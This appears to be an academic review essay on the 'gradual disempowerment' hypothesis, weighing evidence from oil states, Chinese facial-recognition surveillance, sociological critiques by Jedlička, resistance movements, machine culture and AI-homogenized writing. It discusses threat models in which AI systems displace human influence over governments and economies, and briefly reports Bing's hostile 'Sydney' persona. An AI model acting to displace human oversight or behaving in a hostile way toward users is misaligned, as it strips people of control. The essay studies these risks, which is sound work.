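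Oil revenue can also fall, and then rulers need their citizens' money again. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* describes how governments in the region began to raise long-subsidized energy prices. Iran did so in 2010 and Dubai in 2011, but the Arab uprisings delayed increases elsewhere until 2014. Many people then complained on social media, and some Saudis attacked ministers and even members of the royal family. The delay suggests that people who paid little tax still had some influence because they might revolt. AI revenue might never fall like this, and a government living on it might never need its citizens' taxes.

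In another respect, the comparison with oil understates what AI could do. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but oil states still need people to work as soldiers, police officers and officials. AI could reduce the need for them as well.

The research on oil also leaves open what would happen to existing democracies. Andersen and Ross studied whether autocracies become democratic, and evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power does not show that it would turn a democracy into an autocracy. The United States and Canada are among the eleven countries they classed as significant oil producers since 1960, and both remained democracies. But neither closely resembles a state funded by AI, because both governments still got most of their revenue from taxes.

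### Surveillance and protest in China

Some direct evidence on whether AI weakens the threat of revolt comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of government facial recognition contracts with news data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition technology. In the quarter after unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, its public security agencies bought more of it. When unrest was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both, so they repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest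 elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was larger.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest, because the police buy more where there has been trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours unrest. Such weather led to fewer incidents where the police already had more facial recognition. An additional standard deviation of past facial recognition purchases reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in facial recognition and cameras combined reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. Nor did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run prefectures that readily adopt new technology.

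The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in its basic version it is only borderline statistically significant. The police also did not buy the technology at random, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways. The results support the narrow claim that facial recognition makes public protest, one kind of influence, less likely. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

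They also found that police departments hired fewer people one year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits did desk work. This fits the prediction that AI reduces a government's need for people who might refuse orders. But the departments kept hiring, and they still needed people to analyse the software's output.

The contracts also improved the technology. Two years after winning their first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. This creates a feedback loop in which attempts to control unrest fund better AI, which makes control easier.

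### Competition between states

Competition between states might force a government to let its citizens lose influence, even if it wanted them to keep it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued this in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because educated and free citizens made their armies and economies stronger. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Once AI does the producing and fighting, he expects competition to favour governments that restrict civil liberties. At the 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes had warned of similar pressure from technological competition.

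Historical evidence suggests that competition affects how states organise themselves. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over rival forms of organisation partly because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and could therefore wage war more effectively. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among them, apparently because they feared attack or coercion by others.

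These studies support the claims that competition can favour one kind of state over another and that it speeds up the adoption of technology. They do not show that free citizens would make a state weaker once AI did most of the work. Duvenaud expects this mainly because people without jobs would have time to agitate. He thinks a state can tolerate civil disobedience when most people have to go to work, but would collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had all day for it. Governments would also lose one reason to let people move around freely, because people would no longer have to get to work.

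Wiblin questioned this argument because people who can cause so much trouble do not seem to have lost their power. Duvenaud replied that the government would take away their freedom because they are effective activists. The argument then depends on whether the government would succeed, and the Chinese evidence shows that surveillance reduces unrest but does not eliminate it.

Competition between states may also be weaker than Duvenaud expects. In reply to MacInnes, Liam Patell presents a model in which citizens' welfare can survive when only two states compete. His model fits the finding that states adopt technology more slowly when power is concentrated. If a few countries controlled the most capable AI, they might have more freedom to protect their citizens than many evenly matched rivals would.

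### Whether democracy could outlast its causes

Even if citizens won political rights because rulers needed them, those rights might survive after that need ends. Pensioners are a partial test. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, and many live largely on state payments, but politicians still compete for their votes. A defender of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis can reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on everyone else, and that the rules protecting workers' votes also protect theirs. Pensioners show that a group can keep its influence after the state stops needing its labour, but no democracy has yet shown whether nearly the whole population could.

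Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue but matter less. A government would lose little by ignoring voters or restricting their freedom, because voters could no longer retaliate by withholding taxes or work. But someone would still have to want to dismantle democracy, and courts, rival parties and voters can stop them as long as officials and police obey the law. If software replaces the officials and police, the outcome depends on who can give the software orders and who can overrule those orders.

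While voters still have leverage, they could pass laws, such as ones that require a human officer to authorise the use of force or let a court suspend an automated system. Duvenaud doubts that such measures would last. He expects politicians from any party to promise human oversight and then find that competition prevents them from delivering it. However, rival states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons by treaty, so competition does not make restraint impossible, although limits on missiles are easier to verify than limits on software.

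AI could also strengthen participation. Duvenaud himself expects politicians who use AI advisers to represent people's interests better in the short run, and Wiblin observed that AI would help activists too. A resident who cannot afford a lawyer could use an AI assistant to appeal when she is refused a benefit, or to find out how a draft law would affect her. Her explicit influence would increase while her implicit influence declined, but the gain would make up for the loss only if courts and elected bodies could still compel the government to respond.

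## Sociology: institutions, conflict and resistance

Citizens whom the state no longer needs might keep their political rights, but probably only if enough of them organised to defend those rights. Sociologists study when people organise in this way. They hold that people respond to a change according to how they interpret it, so nobody can forecast the effects of AI just by extending a trend in what AI can do.

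Suppose the imaginary town replaces half its clerks with software. Whether it replaces the rest could depend on how residents react as well as on the software's low price. If residents blame the software for a bungled eviction, they may support the remaining clerks in a strike, or elect a council that promises to rehire the clerks who were replaced. If they think the software treats people more fairly than the clerks did, the council can automate more than it had planned. The same software could therefore lead to different results in two similar towns.

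Sociologists discuss human agency in relation to structure, meaning the rules, roles and resources that people find already in place. Anthony Giddens argued in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that structure and action depend on each other. A language limits what its speakers can say, but without it they could say very little, and it survives only because they keep speaking it. Similarly, a town's budget procedure constrains its officials, who maintain it by following it each year and could also change it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Giddens for their claim that people influence the social systems that shape their future. AI complicates Giddens's account because software could keep following a procedure after people had stopped cooperating with it.

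### Jedlička's critique

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a detailed sociological objection to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes AI harms that accumulate until society collapses. He accuses them of technological determinism, of modelling only reinforcing feedback and of treating the public as passive.

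Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change. The economist Robert Heilbroner examined a famous version, in which the hand-mill produces feudalism and the steam-mill produces capitalism. Jedlička distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes, from a weaker form, in which society also affects technology but technical momentum matters more. He thinks determinists are right to emphasise hard limits, such as the energy that machines need. But he prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door. People open the door by inventing something, and then choose whether to go through it.

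Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in the two scenarios makes the danger worse. He thinks a realistic scenario also needs balancing feedback. For example, people who lose their jobs to automation could protest, and the government could respond by restricting automation.

Jedlička argues that both scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition because of the social theory they use. They treat society as a set of systems that affect one another, an approach sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and the people who take part in it.

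### Beliefs and movements

Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could change the course of AI adoption, including self-fulfilling beliefs. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may fail even if its finances were sound. Beliefs about AI could have real effects in the same way. Workers dismissed after a bad business decision may still organise against AI if they think it took their jobs.

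Beliefs have larger effects when organised groups adopt them. Karl Marx's theory, which predicted conflict between workers and the owners of capital, helped to change the society it described. Movements inspired by him used it to justify their demands, while conservatives, fascists and social democrats developed their own ideas to oppose them. Jedlička does not claim that ideas cause conflicts by themselves, and he gives technology a similar supporting role. The printing press helped to spread Reformation ideas, but people had to take them up and fight over them.

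Jedlička expects AI to create opposing camps too. Employees and suppliers of AI companies, and others whose income depends on AI, could join the companies' owners in defending it. People who had lost work or independence could form a movement against it, unless governments compensated them or protected some of their jobs. The public would then be active, but many people would be working to speed up AI adoption.

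Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which society changes abruptly because people expect a technological singularity, the threshold at which AI development transforms society. This can happen whether or not AI ever reaches that threshold. To meet his definition, the reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation are not enough. Such a reaction could prevent the technological singularity.

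### Early choices and different political systems

Past decisions can also limit later ones, which social scientists call path dependence. For example, changing the width of a railway's track is expensive once the track has been laid. In Britain, a dispute over track width ended with a political decision, the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty track widths, or gauges, before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them the standard.

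Jedlička thinks early choices about AI could have similarly lasting effects. Some developers let anyone download and modify their models, while others only sell access. Developers also choose what data to train on and which instructions a model should prioritize. These choices may influence later models and the businesses that depend on them.

Path dependence, however, can support either side of the argument. If the town passed a law requiring a person to sign every eviction order, later councils might find it hard to repeal. They might find it equally hard to reverse course if the town had closed its archive and reorganised its offices around an AI system. Path dependence makes more futures possible, but it also helps explain how a loss of agency could become permanent.

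Jedlička doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because political systems differ. He argues that the European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social insurance may help it cope with job losses. The Chinese Communist Party can control both how organisations use AI and what the public hears about it. The United States relies more on voluntary rules, and its AI companies can influence lawmakers.

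Differences between countries make a loss that is both global and permanent less likely, because some countries might keep the skills and institutions that others would need to recover. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to protect human influence, people may end up with the least influence in the most powerful economies. A government can also restrict AI without giving its citizens more say, so the amount of regulation is a poor indicator of human agency.

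### Attachment and reactance

Jedlička's other mechanisms concern how people feel about AI systems. Children become attached to those who look after and respond to them. He describes a controlled study in which Nozawa and colleagues observed young children at home with robots designed to provide touch and warmth. The robots could not speak, but the children bonded with them within days and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers.

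He suggests that people could form stronger bonds with robots that talk, and that some of these people might later defend AI politically. As an early sign of this, Kulveit and colleagues mention that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI. But a bond that forms within days is a poor guide to how a child will vote twenty years later, and Jedlička acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence that AI replaces human relationships in the long term.

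Reactance works in the opposite direction. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm published the theory that people who think somebody is threatening a freedom they value become motivated to restore it. An old man may be glad to have a robot cook for him but rebel when it forbids him to use the stove.

Jedlička supports this mechanism with psychological theory but offers no historical case. The mechanism also works only when people notice they are losing a freedom. Boudreaux warned that a loss of agency might feel like a convenience, and the old man may never object if the robot cooks every meal until he has forgotten how to cook. Reactance is therefore a better defence against open restrictions than against gradual delegation.

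### How well the charges fit

Kulveit and colleagues pay more attention to resistance than Jedlička's critique suggests. They discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and although they argue that AI would weaken all three, they think people can still intervene successfully.

Jedlička notes their point that AI could help security forces prevent a revolution, but he considers it peripheral to their paper. He also misreads their statement that people might become like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. He takes this to mean that AI systems would neutralise or placate the population, but the passage is about an economy that has become too fast and complex for people to take part in its decisions.

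The charge of technological determinism against Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair. They argue that firms and governments adopt AI for fear of losing to competitors, so the pressure comes from rivalry between organisations and not from the technology itself. But they largely take for granted that AI will become better than people at nearly everything.

Their treatment of balancing feedback is also incomplete. They cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence governments and public attitudes as evidence that economic power can corrupt other parts of society. But many governments eventually restricted smoking and tobacco advertising. The correction was slow and came after great harm, but a model with only reinforcing feedback would not have predicted it.

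Jedlička's critique is strongest for the transition, when people might see their influence shrinking for years while employers and governments still needed many of them. Kulveit and colleagues say little about what people would do with their remaining influence then. If people used it early enough, the later stages might never happen.

But conflict would not necessarily protect human agency. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, so a failed protest can leave people with less influence than before. Jedlička agrees that a government that suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades, and he accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. His argument is a good reason to think a smooth decline is unlikely, but a society could also lose its agency through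 a series of conflicts.

### Competition and the limits of resistance

People have organised to resist machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička cites both to show that people do not quietly accept technology that threatens their living, but he concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Machines eventually took over both weaving and threshing.

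The social scientist Allan Dafoe argues that such resistance tends to fail because of competition. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise his 2015 work, groups are free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale. Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He accepted that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

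Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the country's rulers gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until people had forgotten the technology. This lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had a choice, but only as long as the West did not force another one on them.

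Japan is a single case, and Dafoe chose it because outside pressure is unusually easy to see there. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that the sea had protected the country, which would have had much less freedom on the Asian steppe. The example shows only that competition can end a successful refusal.

Another objection is that societies have followed more varied technological paths than determinists expect. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, collects surprising cases from premodern societies and argues that they should count as evidence, but accepts that critics may doubt their relevance today. That doubt is reasonable, because modern states and companies can learn about and copy a rival's invention much faster than premodern societies could.

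The pressure to compete also varies. Dafoe acknowledges that military competition has declined a great deal. The study of technology adoption over the past two hundred years found faster adoption when power was less concentrated. According to PoliSciData, it also found that changes in the concentration of power came before changes in the speed of adoption. This supports Dafoe's view that competition drives adoption, but it also implies that resistance could achieve more in some periods than in others.

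Dafoe and Jedlička disagree partly because they look at different scales. Dafoe observes that researchers who study particular decisions closely tend to find that people had choices, while those who study centuries tend to find constraints. Both can be right, since a union may really decide how one company uses AI even if competition later drives that company out of business.

Believing that resistance is futile may also help to make it futile. Dafoe notes that critics of AI companies often complain that talk of advanced AI as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining anything else. He replies that people who want to change history need a realistic idea of what is possible, so they do not waste their effort. He works for a company developing such AI, but he first made the argument as an academic.

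### Changing the outcome or only the timing

A delay and a lasting change look the same at first. Suppose the town's clerks go on strike and win a rule that a person must approve every eviction, while neighbouring towns automate their approvals. If the council repeals the rule as soon as taxes fall in those towns, the strike has only delayed automation. The change has lasted if the rule is still in force twenty years later and the people who apply it still reject some evictions. If the rule survives but the clerk approves every order without reading it, the residents have gained very little.

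To find out whether resistance had an effect, a researcher would need to compare places where people resisted with similar places where they did not. Otherwise, clerks may appear to have slowed automation in a town that was too poor to buy the software anyway. The comparison would also have to cover a large enough area, because if a town bans data centres, they may be built in the next county instead.

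The conclusion also depends on which outcome the researcher measures. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, but industrial workers later won the right to form unions and to vote, so mechanisation did not leave them permanently without influence. This supports Jedlička's view that people can reshape the society that a technology creates. But factories still needed workers, so the industrial precedent is weakest for the future that the gradual disempowerment hypothesis considers, in which AI can do nearly all the work.

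Even a delay can change the outcome if people use the time well, for example by creating a public fund that owns a share of AI companies before wages fall. How much a delay helps depends on path dependence. Jedlička thinks early decisions can have lasting effects. Dafoe suspects that path dependence is often weaker than people claim, because some technologies were always much more viable than their rivals.

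### Resistance to AI so far

Opposition to AI already takes several forms. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* describes a 12-minute video called "AI could wipe out the working class", which the American senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Jedlička admits that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, but he expects them to grow, partly because many affected workers are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

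The writers' strike is the most useful of these cases because the writers demanded rules on how studios could use AI. They had influence because the studios still needed their scripts. Such rules will have changed the outcome only if they still hold when studios no longer need most writers.

Public opinion is harder to interpret. Jedlička cites surveys as evidence that people disagree about what AI will do to jobs, trust and government, but he gives no percentages. Even exact percentages would be a poor guide to how many people will act. A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, in which each person joins a protest once enough others have joined, helps explain why.

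Suppose a town has 100 clerks. One will strike alone, another will strike if one colleague does, a third if two do, and so on up to the last clerk, who needs 99. The first clerk walks out, the second follows, and soon all 100 are on strike. If the second clerk instead needs two colleagues to strike first, the first clerk walks out and nobody follows. A survey would find almost identical opinions in the two cases, even though all 100 clerks strike in the first and only one does in the second.

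This is one reason revolutions often surprise even the people who take part. Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Years without much protest would therefore not prove that people had accepted their loss of influence. But the longer they waited, the fewer employers and officials would need their cooperation, and the less a strike could achieve.

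## Anthropology: how culture is passed on and what counts as agency

Anthropologists study how people pass on beliefs and customs. People learn much of what they consider fair from their families, teachers, friends and the media, and this partly determines whether they resist a change. If AI systems produced more of what people read and hear, they could affect which losses of agency people notice and object to. Anthropologists also compare how different societies make decisions, which matters for measuring agency across the world.

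### How ideas spread and persist

In the study of cultural evolution, culture means any information that people learn from one another, such as a recipe, a language or a rule about who inherits a house. In 1985, Boyd and Richerson, whose theory Kulveit and colleagues use, published a mathematical account of how culture changes. People's ideas and practices differ (variation), people pass some of them on (transmission), and some become more common than others (selection).

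*Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2024) explains that people copy one another selectively. They may prefer to copy someone prestigious, or to do what most of their group does. These habits can have unintended results. Conformity can keep groups different from one another, and copying prestigious people can lead people to build ever larger mansions.

An idea can therefore spread without doing its carriers any good. Kulveit and colleagues compare such ideas to parasites, but argue that the need for human carriers has limited the damage. An idea had to offer individuals something, even if only comfort or excitement, and ruinous customs tended to disappear with their communities. For example, if a town decided that all medicine was sinful, many believers would die or move away, and other towns would be unlikely to copy it.

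These limits have always been loose. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide. Slavery lasted for centuries in powerful societies, because a custom can ruin many lives without weakening the community that practises it. The second limit depends on competition between groups, and Mesoudi notes that researchers still disagree about how much such competition explains human cooperation. Removing the need for human carriers would therefore matter most for ideas so harmful that they would otherwise destroy their own supporters.

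*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) makes the more basic objection that Darwinian theories of culture treat people as passive imitators, although an idea can change a great deal while one person thinks it through. Jedlička similarly complains that the gradual disempowerment hypothesis treats the public as passive. Kulveit and colleagues do accept that people guide culture deliberately, for example through education and criticism. If people often work ideas out for themselves, a theory of copying leaves out a defence they have against harmful ideas.

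### Machine culture

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define "machine culture", the title of their paper, as culture that machines generate or mediate. They expect AI to change cultural variation, transmission and selection at the same time.

Their best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, won four of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol. For one of its moves, it calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have chosen it. As rated by a similar program, the quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after the match. Players copied AlphaGo, but they also developed moves unlike both its moves and those of earlier players.

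*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used an experiment and a simulation to study when people keep what a machine has discovered. They keep a discovery only if they can learn it, teach it to others and recognise that it works. Go players, for example, can study a game move by move and see who won. A town council might never understand why its software's budgets were better, and would then have to keep using the software to keep the benefit. A machine's discovery can therefore increase people's agency if they can learn it, or make them more dependent on the machine if they cannot.

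Chatbots affect transmission because people learn from them as they would from a teacher or a book. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest this could preserve written knowledge more accurately but also amplify human biases. Recommender systems affect selection by suggesting whom to follow or what to read. People in turn select among machines. Developers train AI models on users' feedback, which could favour believable myths over the truth. Brinkmann and colleagues present these effects as tentative conjectures.

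The cultural evolution researcher Michael Muthukrishna emphasises what AI could add. The investment firm Baillie Gifford's *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026) paraphrases him as describing AI as a new system of learning that searches all of human culture for patterns people would miss. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could also replace people in every role they play in culture. They give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these posts and articles entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make another company's model behave similarly.

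Sydney is weak evidence that culture can be passed on without people, because people spread the original conversations and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent behaviour like Sydney's. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that AI agents could have a culture of their own, because they differ in behaviour and successful behaviour can spread among them. But an idea that circulated only among machines would harm people only if the machines acted on it or persuaded people of it. The danger would depend on how much people had delegated to the machines.

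Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the view that large models are intelligent agents. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), they compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, because the models summarise and reorganise what people have already made. If they are right, culture is less likely to develop independently of people. People could still lose agency, as they sometimes do when dealing with a bureaucracy.

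### Does AI make people write alike?

If many people rely on the same few AI models, their writing and ideas may become more alike, leaving less variation for others to choose from. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed.

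The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a small to medium effect (0.44 standard deviations). AI moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unassisted style more than it moved American writing towards the Indians' style (0.22 against 0.12 standard deviations). Descriptions of the Hindu festival of Diwali often included details of worship when written without AI, but tended to mention family gatherings and gifts when written with it.

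A program correctly guessed the writer's nationality for 82.9% of the leave emails written without AI, but for only 60% of those written with it. Better grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. But the main statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats 6,960 comparisons between pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote the texts.

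In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Sakai, Shoda and colleagues tested whether the influence could also run the other way. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a boss in their own language. Participants wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could edit AI drafts, one direct and one full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers counted expressions of politeness and indirectness per 100 words.

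The direct draft changed the Japanese participants' score by 3.70 on average, and the deferential draft changed it by only 0.23. For Americans, the direct draft changed the score by 0.53 and the deferential one by 4.90. An American assistant could therefore make Japanese emails blunter, and a Japanese one could make American emails more apologetic.

Much of this result follows from how little people changed the drafts. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so people whose own style differed most from the draft changed the most. The effect could be smaller in everyday use, because Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of drafts with a strong contrast and analysed only people who had requested both. When the researchers prompted three AI models in Japanese, the models wrote more deferential drafts than in English, so AI does not always impose an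 American style.

The result also depends on what people use AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 318 native and 326 non-native English speakers to invent metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. One group worked alone. Another received metaphors from GPT-4o that they could use or change. A third invented their own metaphors and received help only with explaining them. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

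| Use of AI | Similarity, native speakers | Similarity, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps explain the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became clearly more alike when AI suggested them, but not when people invented their own and AI helped with the wording. Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. This difference was not detectable when AI suggested the metaphors, but a direct test of whether AI had reduced it was inconclusive. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, texts from both AI groups were more alike than those from people who worked alone. Help with wording therefore seems to preserve people's ideas but make their style more uniform. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and findings about short metaphors may not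 apply to novels or political arguments.

Each writer can still gain from accepting AI's ideas, even though the habit leaves everyone with fewer ideas to choose from. A separate group of 351 people, who did not know which texts involved AI, rated the metaphors as more fitting and better explained when AI had suggested them. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work on stories, where AI improved each writer's rating but made the stories more similar.

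Replacing writers altogether could reduce variety further. Dong and Yakura gave three AI models descriptions of the participants' backgrounds and had them do the same task. In the main comparison, the models' most varied set of metaphors was 75.3% as diverse as the set people wrote alone. Settings that made the output more random increased variety, but the only one that approached human levels also produced a lot of gibberish.

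Writing can become more uniform without a loss of agency. A Japanese employee who sends a blunt email may still be able to write a polite one, and she may be glad to save the time. To test this, researchers would have to take the AI away after months of use and see whether she could still write in the style she wanted. None of these three experiments did so. Over longer periods, researchers would also have to separate the influence of AI from ordinary change, because people have always borrowed words and customs from one another, often by choice. *Technohybridism* (2026) addresses this problem for language.

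### What people do with automated systems

Ethnographers could help fill this gap because they spend months or years with a group of people, watching what they do as well as asking them about it. Suppose two clerks each approve 98% of what the town's eviction software recommends. An ethnographer who sat in their office might learn that one clerk disagrees with many recommendations but fears being blamed if she overrides one. The other may have worked out which details to change so that the software recommends what he has already decided. Only the second clerk still influences the outcome, but their approval records look the same.

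A single measure can be misleading about how much writers rely on AI. Participants in Agarwal's experiment accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, and dismissed most of the others within half a second by continuing to type. No Indian participant whose log the researchers examined ended up writing about the first celebrity the system suggested. But AI still supplied about half the text in the essays of Indians who used it, so they relied heavily on the suggestions they accepted.

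Some Americans in Sakai's experiment who never requested a draft said that their own words felt more genuine, or that they did not trust AI with delicate matters. Their short written answers online cannot show whether they would feel the same at work, with a manager waiting for the email. An ethnographer could observe this, although people may behave differently when watched.

Ethnography can show a risk assessor what to count. If clerks in several offices defer to software because they fear blame, the assessor could survey thousands of clerks about what happens to those who override it. Ethnography cannot provide the probability that a risk assessment needs, because findings from one office may not hold in another.

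### Whose choice counts

A measure of agency also has to specify whose agency it measures. Sakai and colleagues summarise research finding that people in many Western countries tend to define themselves by their own qualities and goals, and people in many East Asian countries by their relationships. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that much human thinking takes place in communities and networks, through political, legal and scientific institutions. On this account, even people who prize independence make many decisions collectively.

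Suppose a young woman's family meets to discuss whether she should take a job in the city. She speaks, her grandmother objects, and they agree that she will go after the harvest. A survey question about whether she makes her own career decisions would record low agency, although she helped make a decision that she and her family accept. If her younger sister asks a chatbot and leaves without consulting anyone else, the survey would record a gain in agency. But the family would have lost influence, and the sister might have gained less agency than the survey suggests if the chatbot gives every young person in the village the same advice.

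Comparisons of AI use between countries have a similar problem. In Sakai's experiment, 96.6% of the Japanese participants requested both drafts, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. An index that treated every use of AI as lost agency would rank the Japanese lower. But Sakai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 28% of people in Japan were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans. The difference in requests may therefore reflect attitudes to AI, and may not be good evidence of who can write an email without it.

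Assessors should not assume they know what a culture values, either. Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire on ten values. Indians and Americans differed significantly on eight of them, but not on self-direction, which concerns independent thought and action. The Indian participants were mostly well-educated online workers, so they may not be typical of their country. The finding is still a reason not to assume that Indians care less than Americans about choosing for themselves.

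Respect for cultural differences can also lead an assessor to overlook a lack of agency. If the family would have forbidden the young woman to speak, calling the decision collective would not give her any influence over it. An assessor could ask people in each society who ought to take part in a decision, then find out whether the people named can still change the result. Tracking the answers over time within one society would avoid some misleading comparisons between societies, but it would not settle which definition of agency to use.

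### The comparison with Indigenous cultures

Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while their cultures remain marginal. This comparison makes relative disempowerment easier to imagine and shows why the amount of art or music people produce is a poor indicator of their influence.

The comparison is much weaker as a precedent for how disempowerment might happen. Settlers and their governments took most of Indigenous peoples' land, often by force, and sent many Indigenous children to boarding schools that suppressed their languages. This is very different from losing influence by gradually adopting a convenient technology. The influence Indigenous peoples lost also passed to other people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that people in general could lose influence.

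The loss was neither total nor necessarily permanent. Many tribes in the United States have their own governments and courts, and communities across the continent are working to revive their languages. They have won back some rights through lawsuits, protests and negotiations with governments run by other humans. Humanity might not have the same options if AI systems had taken over the courts and governments it would need to appeal to.

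Calling these cultures marginal also measures them by their influence within the surrounding state. A community may care more about whether it can govern its own land and raise its children in its own language. By that standard, it could have a good deal of agency with little national influence, as long as the national government could not overrule it on those matters.

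## Biology: selection for delegating to machines

Selection can spread ideas without anyone intending it, and it can also act on firms. If firms that delegate many decisions to AI grow faster than their rivals, the economy as a whole will delegate more, even if no firm changes its policy.

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differential success. Boyd and Richerson's account of culture uses much the same conditions. Among firms, there is variation if some delegate more to machines than others, inheritance if a firm's policy this year resembles last year's, and differential success if the firms that delegate more expand faster. If firms instead picked a new policy at random every year, those that delegated more might still grow faster each year, but the economy would not gradually come to delegate more.

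### How much growth differences can achieve

An equation by the geneticist George Price shows how much of a change comes from selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the share of a firm's decisions that it delegates, w is the factor by which the firm grows (1.05 for growth of 5%), and Δz is the change in z within the firm. A bar and E both denote an average across firms in which larger firms count for more. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and delegation, which is positive if firms that delegate more tend to grow faster.

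The covariance term measures selection, in which firms grow at different rates but keep their policies. The other term measures change during transmission, which occurs in animals when offspring differ from their parents, for example through mutation. In firms, it covers every change of policy, whether a firm copies a rival or buys an AI system on its own initiative.

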